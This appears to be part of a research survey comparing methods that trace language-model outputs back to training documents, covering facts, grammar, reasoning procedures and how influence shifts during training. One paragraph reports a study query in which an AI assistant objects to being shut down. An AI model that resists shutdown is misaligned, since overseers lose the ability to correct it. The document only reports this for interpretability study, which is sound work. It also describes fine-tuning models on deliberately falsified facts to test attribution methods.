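BM25 was much better at finding documents that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much. Poor choices by BM25 don't explain the gap. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points.

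Many of TrackStar's top documents mentioned only part of the fact. For facts that came up 100 to 1,000 times in the training data, nearly 40% of the top documents stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the two names in it. These partial matches can make an answer more likely in general. When the model wrongly said that the word "Présent" was English, one of the top results was a web page that repeated "only available in English" over and over. Training on that page would probably make "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages.

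The one-step test favours gradient methods, because comparing gradients predicts what one training step will do. The test shows which documents would strengthen the answer now, and these may not be the ones that taught it to the model. BM25 is better for finding documents that support a claim, or that contain an error someone wants to correct, and it needs far less computation. The influential documents and the supporting documents may overlap more as models improve, since Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top documents stated the fact more often in larger models and later in training.

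### Facts with altered names

BM25 does well on facts partly because the question and the supporting document contain the same names. On an older benchmark of this kind, Jiao and colleagues found that BM25 put 78 to 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while no gradient method put more than 26% there. They then designed a test in which matching words would help less.

They fine-tuned three models on 5,473 short facts, after making some of them false. For each of 20 pairs of names, they took the examples whose answer was one name and replaced it with the other name in half of them. One altered example gave Canada instead of Italy as the country where caciocavallo, a cheese, was created. The fine-tuned models then made similar mistakes on new prompts, such as answering "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. These false answers were the queries, and the measures had to find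 the altered examples that caused them.

The table shows Recall@50, the share of the relevant training examples that appear in the top 50. Each pair of names had about 60 altered examples on average, so even a perfect ranking would often score below 1.

| Measure | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| RepSim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
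| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |

The advantage of gradients over activations depends on the model and the gradient method. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines, which include the activation-based RepSim. This is true on Pythia-1B, but on Llama-3.1-8B gradient cosine tied with RepSim, and LESS and the gradient dot product did worse than RepSim.

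Retraining revealed a difference between RepSim and gradient cosine, which had tied. Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples for each name and fine-tuned the models again. Llama-3.1-8B gave the false answer 20.2% of the time without RepSim's choices and 1.0% of the time without gradient cosine's. The two methods may find equally many altered examples, but gradient cosine may rank the most effective ones first.

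The queries were prompts on which the first model always gave the false answer, so the rate might have fallen somewhat even after retraining on the same data. On Pythia-1B, the rates after retraining were almost equal, at 12.7% and 13.3%, even though gradient cosine had a clear lead in recall. Randomness in training may also have affected the figures.

The task also involves more than facts. None of the altered examples has to mention Ferrero, so the model learns something closer to a rule that replaces Italy with Canada. The results may therefore apply as much to finding the sources of a simple skill as to tracing a fact.

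### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues provided early evidence on more complex behaviour in 2023. They applied EK-FAC influence functions to four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights and read the training passages that ranked highest for each query.

In one query, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the query but little of its meaning. One was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew can't stay, and another top passage was about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues saw the same shift from shared words to shared themes in queries about maths and programming. Larger models also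 showed more influence between languages.

The influence was spread over many passages. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. No single passage had an estimated effect large enough to account for a whole answer, so removing the top passage would change little.

Surprisingly, a passage had a substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For a question about Australia's capital, a document that says "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would therefore have much less influence than one that names Australia first. BM25 ignores word order, so it would treat the two documents alike.

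This was evidence that gradient methods can link texts with few words in common. But people judged the links by reading the passages, and readers can easily find a theme that connects two passages after the fact. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a local adjustment of the finished model, not against retraining without the passages.

### Procedures behind reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare facts and skills directly. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they wrote 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple maths (two-step arithmetic, slopes or linear equations). They then estimated the influence of five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, on the model's full answer to each question,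 including its written reasoning.

If a model learns a general procedure, the same documents should help with every question that uses it. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the influence scores of all five million documents for each pair of questions. Questions that needed the same procedure with different numbers often had positively correlated scores, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. (Statistical significance means little here, because with five million documents even a correlation of 0.003 would be highly significant.)

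They also looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Individual documents usually influenced reasoning less than facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

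The lack of answers in the top 500 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may partly reflect how few answers the sample contained. A search of part of the sample found a complete worked answer for only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, though it found some of the steps for 13. The sample was also a small part of the pretraining data, so it could have missed rare documents with a large influence on reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant.

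A more serious objection is that influence may depend on the answer's format. Kim and colleagues found that gradients grouped benchmark questions by answer format far more than by task, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the formatting of reasoning steps seems to cause some of the correlation. To rule out a superficial explanation, they tried control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and these mostly didn't correlate. But questions that need no reasoning are presumably answered without worked steps, so the controls can't fully separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of how people write it out.

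The comparisons between tasks provide better evidence against the objection. Answers about slopes and answers about arithmetic both contain worked steps, yet their influence scores mostly didn't correlate. The documents with code for slopes also look quite different from the model's written explanations. Form probably explains part of the pattern, but a general preference for step-by-step text can't explain why different documents mattered for different procedures.

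In a smaller test with fine-tuning data, Ruis and colleagues found that removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing those with the highest gradient similarity or a random set. This supports EK-FAC in general, but not the specific claim about pretraining. They didn't test that claim by removing the influential documents and repeating the pretraining, because this would have taken too much compute.

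### Choosing data to teach a skill

If gradients can identify documents that teach a skill, they should also be good at choosing training data for it. Jiao and colleagues tested this by using each measure to select fine-tuning examples for three benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and BBH (hard reasoning problems). They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each selection.

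| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1 |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11 |

RDS+, which compares weighted averages of activations, did best overall. Neither gradient method beat random selection on any of the three benchmarks. Gradients clearly did best in the original tests of LESS, but those tests used an older model and a different pool of data. A stronger model may benefit less from carefully chosen examples. Scores for the random selections also varied by up to 1.5 points on MMLU, so most of the gaps in the table are too small to rank the methods reliably.

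The results were similar for pretraining. Jiao and colleagues used each method to choose the next 100,000 training examples for a one-billion-parameter model that had already trained for 30,000 steps, then averaged the model's scores on seven tests. The average was 49.83 with random selection, 50.23 with RepSim, and 50.26 with both BM25 and gradient cosine, although gradient cosine used 11 times as much compute as BM25. Choosing examples with a classifier that rates how educational a document is gave a higher average than any of these, 50.63.

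Jiao and colleagues also selected examples by training on each one and measuring how much the loss on a reference task changed. This scored 50.36, still below the classifier, which makes it less likely that poor approximations explain the gradient result. The documents that help most with one task right away aren't necessarily the best data for a broad range of skills.

Data selection gives only indirect evidence about the sources of a capability. It shows which data would improve the model if training continued, whereas the sources of a capability are the data from which the model learned it. For example, a textbook could be excellent training data for a model that learned the same skill from web forums.

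### Retraining without the property

To find out whether influential documents really contain what the model learned from, one needs a case where the answer is known. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, created such cases by retraining models of the GPT-2 type on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a point of grammar or a fact, and separate the training sentences that have it from those that don't.
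2. Train one model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Rank the training sentences by their influence on those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The second step makes the test unusually strong because it confirms that the model needed the removed sentences to answer correctly. The ranking used pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one.

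They compared three gradient methods. GradSim is the cosine similarity of compressed gradients, while TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, also correct for curvature. The table shows results for the largest training sets. Grammar accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the correct sentence, so guessing would give 50%. For facts, the model must pick the right answer from a list under three different wordings.

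| Property | Accuracy with all sentences | Accuracy after removal | Best share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("few", not "all") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% |
| Word order in questions with "which" | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
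| Facts, general text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Sentences with the property scored higher on average than other sentences for most combinations of property, method and amount of training data. But for every property except "there are", about half or more of the ten highest-scoring sentences lacked it. K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. Correcting for curvature therefore seems worthwhile when looking for the source of a property.

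BM25 found reflexives perfectly, probably because the two sentences in each pair differ in the word that defines the property. It matched the best gradient method on questions with "which" and did worse on everything else. The sentence pairs were essential for some properties. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for "there are", "which" and facts, but much less useful for reflexives and words such as "anymore". To use such a pair, someone investigating an ordinary model output would first have to write a suitable incorrect version.

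Many of the top sentences without the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but a model could learn from it to connect "boy" with "his" and so with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite concurrent work by Dai and others, who tested such indirect evidence on 15 points of grammar. Accuracy fell more when Dai and others removed the most influential sentences that the grammar filters hadn't matched than when they removed the same number at random, so at least some of these apparent errors are real sources.

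For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing out gradient length, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight. The score for facts is also somewhat too strict, because it counts only sentences with both names as correct, although the researchers had also removed sentences with one name if that name was rare.

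The accuracy figures show that the sources of a fact can be hard to define. The Wikipedia model correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that had enough support in its training data. It lost only 261 of these after the removal, so it still answered about 60% correctly. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the model could also have predicted answers from a person's name or from related facts. Attributing a fact to a few documents is often too simple, even for small models.

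Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and their largest was no bigger than GPT-2 medium, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. They also didn't test activation similarity or the loss kernel, though their procedure would work for both.

### Influence changes during training

All of these experiments compute gradients or activations late in or after training, but a document's effect on a skill can depend on when the model is trained on it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tracks this effect by computing the local Bayesian influence function (BIF) at many points during training. The BIF is the negative covariance of two losses under perturbation.

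Its simplest experiment uses a small linear network that learns the features of a few animals and plants. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then birds from mammals. In the early stage, training on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow", because both are animals. Later it raises that loss, because the network now has to tell them apart. Leaving "dog" out and retraining gave the same pattern. Leaving a training item out for only a short period changed the loss most if that period included the BIF's peak.

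The peak follows from how covariance works. Suppose that a model is about to switch from one way of predicting text to another, and that a share π of the perturbed models already use the new way. The covariance of the losses on documents A and B is then the average covariance within each group of models, plus

π(1 − π) × (change in A's loss) × (change in B's loss)

where each change is the difference in average loss between the old way and the new one. If the switch lowers A's loss by 2 and B's by 1, this term is 0.5 when half the models have switched, but only 0.02 when 99% have. Two documents that depend on the same new skill are therefore strongly related while the model is learning it, and may look almost unrelated afterwards.

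Language models show similar changes. Some tokens repeat an earlier pattern in the text, so a model can predict them by copying. In the Pythia models, the influence of these tokens on one another began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then fell. Opening and closing brackets and similar marks helped each other early in training, but this soon reversed as the models learned to distinguish them. In a separate small model, giving repeated patterns more weight sped up the copying mechanism's development much more if done just as the mechanism began to form than if done earlier.

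A measure taken only on the final model can therefore miss the source of a skill. The documents the model learned it from may now have almost no gradient, or their influence may have changed sign. A similar problem may have affected TrackStar's search for facts. Fewer of its top documents stated the fact when that fact appeared more than 10,000 times in the training data. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early and the gradients then faded, although errors in the list of facts probably also contributed.

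Adding up scores over checkpoints, as TracIn does, recovers some of the early influence but can hide a reversal. If training on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow" by 0.4 early on and raises it by 0.3 later, the total shows a drop of only 0.1. That total correctly measures the overall effect, but it makes an example that strongly affected the loss at both stages look unimportant. Keeping the scores for each stage separate avoids this.

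Sources may be even harder to recognise when they share no subject matter with the capability. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or maths, and found that this improved what they learned afterwards. The early data may have helped by building general mechanisms that the model then used to learn from other documents. BM25 would be unlikely to connect such data with a maths question, and the finished model's gradients and activations might not show the connection either.

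The evidence for changing influence comes mostly from a toy network, small language models and broad classes of tokens. It doesn't yet show how to trace a complex skill such as arithmetic to particular documents in a large model. A sensible first attempt would be to compare documents at checkpoints from the period when the model's score on that skill rose fastest. This is possible only if the developer saved those checkpoints.
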